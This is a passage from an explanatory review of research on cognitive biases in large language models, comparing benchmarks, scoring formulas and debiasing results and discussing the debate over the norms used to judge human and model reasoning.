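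*The Bias is in the Details* did find that larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, though the improvement levelled off above about 32 billion parameters. Each of its 220 scenarios, written with psychologists, had 25 variations at each of five levels of detail, for 27,500 prompts in all. The models answered in their own words, and software inferred which option each answer favoured. The rate of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

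The two studies may disagree because *The Bias is in the Details* classifies single answers, with no control version of each question. In one of its examples, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate, and choosing the second counts as framing bias. A weak model might choose the second surgeon only because it didn't work out that 11% mortality means 89% survival. Larger models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so they would look less biased even if wording affected them just as much.

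The paper also reports that reasoning models resisted framing better than other models of their size, with no comparable gain on other biases. However, in its own results, QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, beat Qwen2.5 32B by 22 percentage points on framing, 19 on representativeness and 17 on reading a good or bad meaning into ambiguous situations.

The *CogBias* benchmark from Huang and colleagues sorts biases into four families, each with its own data and measure. Qwen2.5 72B's answers shifted least on judgment tasks, but in 66% of comparisons it changed its choice when the options were reordered, compared with 30% for GPT-4o-mini. All three models chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, where chance would give 36.8%. Huang and colleagues warn that the figures for different families are not comparable.

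Figures from different studies are not comparable either, even for the same bias. Suppose a cue raises a model's answer by ten percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. The size of the effect then depends on the formula:

| Answer without and with the cue | Malberg and colleagues' usual score | Score in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* | Shift in points, as in *CogBias* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, then 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10 |
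| 80%, then 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 10 |

Malberg and colleagues divide the shift between the two answers by the larger answer, while *The Long Road to the Same Answer* divides it by the length of the scale. *The Bias is in the Details* would ignore the first answer and score only whether the second was the biased option.

Huang and colleagues reduced bias scores by 26% to 32% by adjusting activations along learned "bias directions". In their control experiments, random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others.

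These controls make it doubtful that the researchers had located the biases themselves. Their score is the share of answers that count as biased, so almost any disturbance that made the answers less predictable might lower it. The adjustment also lowered the models' average performance on 25 other benchmarks. Llama's fell by less than one point, but Qwen's fell by 19 points with the adjustment for judgment biases.

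### Change between model generations

An early study suggested that the problem might disappear as models improved. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The study also used semantic illusions, questions with a false detail that readers tend to miss. GPT-3 made intuitive errors much like people's, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them.

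Newer models have continued to improve on questions like these, which have one right answer. But GPT-4 and its successors later showed framing effects, anchoring and omission bias in other experiments.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* seems to show a larger change. It took its test items from Malberg and colleagues, whose models had an average framing score of 0.41. It found −0.34 in seven newer models, and different denominators can't explain the change of sign.

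The order of subtraction might explain some of the reported reversals. Malberg and colleagues' usual formula multiplies the sign *k* by the control answer minus the treatment answer. The newer paper multiplies the benchmark's *k* by the treatment answer minus the control answer. With the same *k*, these formulas give opposite signs. If nothing else in the calculation corrects for this, some of the reversals could be ordinary human-like biases. Comparing the formulas isn't enough to tell, because the benchmark scores some tests by their distance from a reference value, but other researchers could check using the newer paper's public data and code. The paper's results on the absolute size of the biases would not change.

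### The dispute over standards

Kahneman and Tversky compared people's judgments and decisions with the standards of probability theory, logic and consistent choice. They looked for errors in particular because errors can be evidence of which heuristic people use. Many mental processes could lead to a correct answer, but each heuristic should produce its own characteristic errors.

Gerd Gigerenzer objected to the standards, arguing in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory. One of his arguments, about single events, relies on the frequentist view that a probability is the share of cases in some class that have a property. A particular woman such as Linda either is a bank teller or isn't, so on this view there is no correct probability for an answer to violate.

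Choosing the class is a related difficulty. An operation's chance of success may be 80% among all patients and 60% among patients over 70, and a question about one patient may not specify which class to use. Gigerenzer (2001) complains that researchers impose "content-blind norms", which they apply without first analysing the problem or how people understand it. Gigerenzer (1996) also argues in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that the proposed heuristics are too vague to test.

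Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that people also make large, systematic errors when they judge frequencies, and that the objection about single events doesn't apply to these judgments. They took Gigerenzer to be denying that any standard applies to single events. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* defends a milder reading of him, in which appropriate standards may exist but researchers have assumed them without argument.

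Gigerenzer's alternative is ecological rationality, which judges a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where people use it. A biased rule can win this contest. If we leave out unavoidable noise, the average squared error of a prediction is

bias² + variance

where the bias is how far the predictions are off on average and the variance is how much they scatter. A rule with no bias and a standard deviation of 10 has an average squared error of 100. A simpler rule that is 4 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5, has an error of 16 + 25 = 41.

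Under resource-rational analysis, the best way to reach an answer also depends on effort. It is the one that best balances accuracy and effort, so some error can be acceptable. The philosopher David Thorstad gives an example in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. People asked when George Washington was first elected president may start from 1776 and adjust upwards. Their typical answer is about 1786.5, and the right one is 1789.

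Suppose that each step of adjustment halves the remaining gap, which starts at 13 years, and that a step of thinking costs as much as an error of *c* years. The total cost after *n* steps is

13/2ⁿ + *cn*

If *c* is 1, the best choice is to stop after three steps, which leaves a gap of 1.6 years. If *c* is 0.1, the best choice is to stop after seven, which leaves a gap of about 0.1 years. A pull towards the starting point can therefore be part of the best available strategy, but it should shrink as the penalty for each step of thinking falls.

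### Which defences carry over to a model

Thorstad asks whether arguments that defend human reasoning also work for models. Thorstad counts a model's behaviour as a cognitive bias if the same behaviour would be a bias in a person, to avoid deciding whether norms apply to models at all.

Some claims of bias are mistaken because the researchers chose the wrong standard. In a study that Thorstad criticises, Lin and Ng (2023) trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories. One category, "no interaction", made up 85.2% of the data. Lin and Ng then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model should choose each category 20% of the time. After training on the full data, the model chose "no interaction" about 72% of the time, and they called this availability bias.

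A model with no other information should rely on the base rate, according to Bayes' theorem. The model's 72% was, if anything, too low. The proposed standard also depends on arbitrary labels. If Lin and Ng had merged the four kinds of interaction into one category, the "unbiased" rate for "no interaction" would have been 50%.

*The Bias is in the Details* has a similar problem. In one test, a model must say whether a casually dressed man or a formally dressed one is more likely to be a photographer, and only "it could be either" counts as unbiased. If photographers dress casually more often than other people do, clothing is evidence. In another example, a player chooses between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average. The paper counts choosing the certain 100 as biased, although expected utility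 theory allows a cautious player to do so. Models scored worst on representativeness, the bias that the photographer question tests.

Thorstad's defence of the usual mistake on the Wason selection task is more debatable. For the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the other side, logic requires checking the D and the 7. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that people are instead trying to learn whether D and 3 go together at all. Suppose that 10% of cards have a D and 20% have a 3, and that two hypotheses are equally likely: every D has a 3 behind it, or the two sides are unrelated. The expected information from turning each card, measured in bits, is then

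| Card | D | 3 | 7 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On this reading, D and 3 are the best choices, and people often pick them. Thorstad argues that a model's choices should be interpreted as charitably as people's, and perhaps more so, since a model has the computing power for such calculations. But the defence depends on how the subject understands the question. It is weak when the question is explicitly which cards could show the rule to be false, just as a preference for believable conclusions does not excuse an error when the question is only about validity.

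The objection about single events applies equally to people and models, but it doesn't answer every charge of inconsistency against either. A user can compare the probabilities a model gives for "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist". If the user bets based on them, the conjunction rule matters even if no frequency makes either number correct.

The claim that a habit is ecologically rational needs more evidence for a model than for a person. People developed their habits in the situations where they use them, whereas a model learns from text and then answers prompts that may look quite different. Deferring to a majority might help a model with ordinary questions but hurt it in a test where the majority is always wrong. To find out whether a habit helps in practice, researchers would have to measure accuracy on a representative sample of real prompts, with and without the habit. Most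 of the test sets instead use prompts designed to mislead.

Resource-rational analysis makes a prediction that is easier to test. If a bias comes from saving effort, more reasoning should reduce it. A model has no effort of its own to save, but its developer and user pay for every token, and training can reward short answers. The belief bias of Qwen3 14B fits the prediction, since it nearly vanished when the model reasoned first.

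It does not fit the results of *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. Claude Haiku 4.5's biases did not shrink as its reasoning increased from none to an average of about 600 tokens. The test covers only a limited range, partly because requested limits on reasoning did not work as intended. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded it. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect, and the drop was not quite significant.

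Thorstad (2024) concedes in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, that models show a framing effect on the outbreak problem, and calls it undesirable.

### Cognitive effects and tests made for people

A cognitive effect is a regular pattern in how people perform a task. It is a bias only if it violates a standard. For example, people compare two numbers faster when the numbers are far apart, such as 2 and 9, than when they are close, such as 8 and 9. This "distance effect" involves no mistake. *Cognitive effects in large language models* found it in GPT-3, along with priming and two other effects, but not anchoring.

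Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, complain that language-processing researchers often confuse effects with biases and so overlook how the effects might be useful. The photographer question shows how this can happen. Relying on a resemblance is an effect, but calling it a bias requires showing that relying on it was wrong.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They compare giving a model a psychological test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. Psychologists check that a test's questions measure the intended trait in a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and those checks do not automatically apply to a model.

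The property they want researchers to check is called measurement invariance. (This is different from the invariance of answers across wordings.) It requires that

P(answers | trait, group) = P(answers | trait)

so that two test-takers with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give any set of answers, whichever group they belong to. If this fails between people and models, equal scores need not mean the same thing.

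Personality test scores can mislead. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every statement. It scores 4 on "I am talkative" and, because the scale is reversed for "I am quiet", 6 − 4 = 2 on that statement. The average is 3, near the typical human score, even though the model gave the same answer to both. Sühr and colleagues argue that a comparison like this proves little because its result is so unlikely to count against the claim being tested.

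This criticism applies less to matched prompts. If a model gives a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts, the answers conflict whether or not the model has anything like a human trait. The criticism does apply when researchers treat an anchoring score as a stable property of a model, since Bose's results show how much the score depends on the questions.

Similar scores aren't enough to show that a model reasons like a person. Lampinen and colleagues found some further evidence: the models' answer distributions were related to how long people took on the same problems. This is a stricter test than comparing average accuracy, but it doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

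### Whether to remove a bias

Dentella and colleagues question two assumptions behind attempts to remove cognitive biases: that the biases do no good, and that a model without them would be neutral. They give the example of a self-driving car heading towards three pedestrians. If it turns left, it will hit one person instead. A car with a bias towards inaction will keep going. Training it to turn wouldn't make it neutral, because turning is also a moral choice.

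They also worry that if developers call a model unbiased, people could become less likely to question its advice. People already tend to trust automated tools too much.

Developers could try to remove all cognitive biases, or keep the ones that work well in practice. Dentella and colleagues point out that the second policy also needs a value judgment, because someone has to decide what counts as working well. The answer may differ between cultures, age groups and situations, and a global product would spread one group's answer to everyone.

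This argument is persuasive for omission bias, where moral theories disagree about the right choice. It is much weaker for order effects. A judge model's preference for whichever summary comes second reflects no one's values and benefits no user. Developers can average the verdicts over both orders without deciding which summary should win. Dentella and colleagues extend their argument to biases found only in models, such as yes–no bias, but when a small change in the question reverses the advice a person gets, the reversal does not reflect a different moral outlook.

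The reply works because consistency leaves most value judgments open. A car can be consistent whether it always turns or never turns. Sovrano and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their software tests, where they expect that biasing cues won't change a model's decision, whether or not that decision is correct.

Someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant, which can be hard when wording or order reflects what a user wants. They must also decide which answer the model should give consistently. In the loan example, invariance requires group A's approval rate to be the same under both wordings, but whether that rate should be 70%, 58% or something else depends partly on how the bank weighs a bad loan against turning away a reliable borrower.
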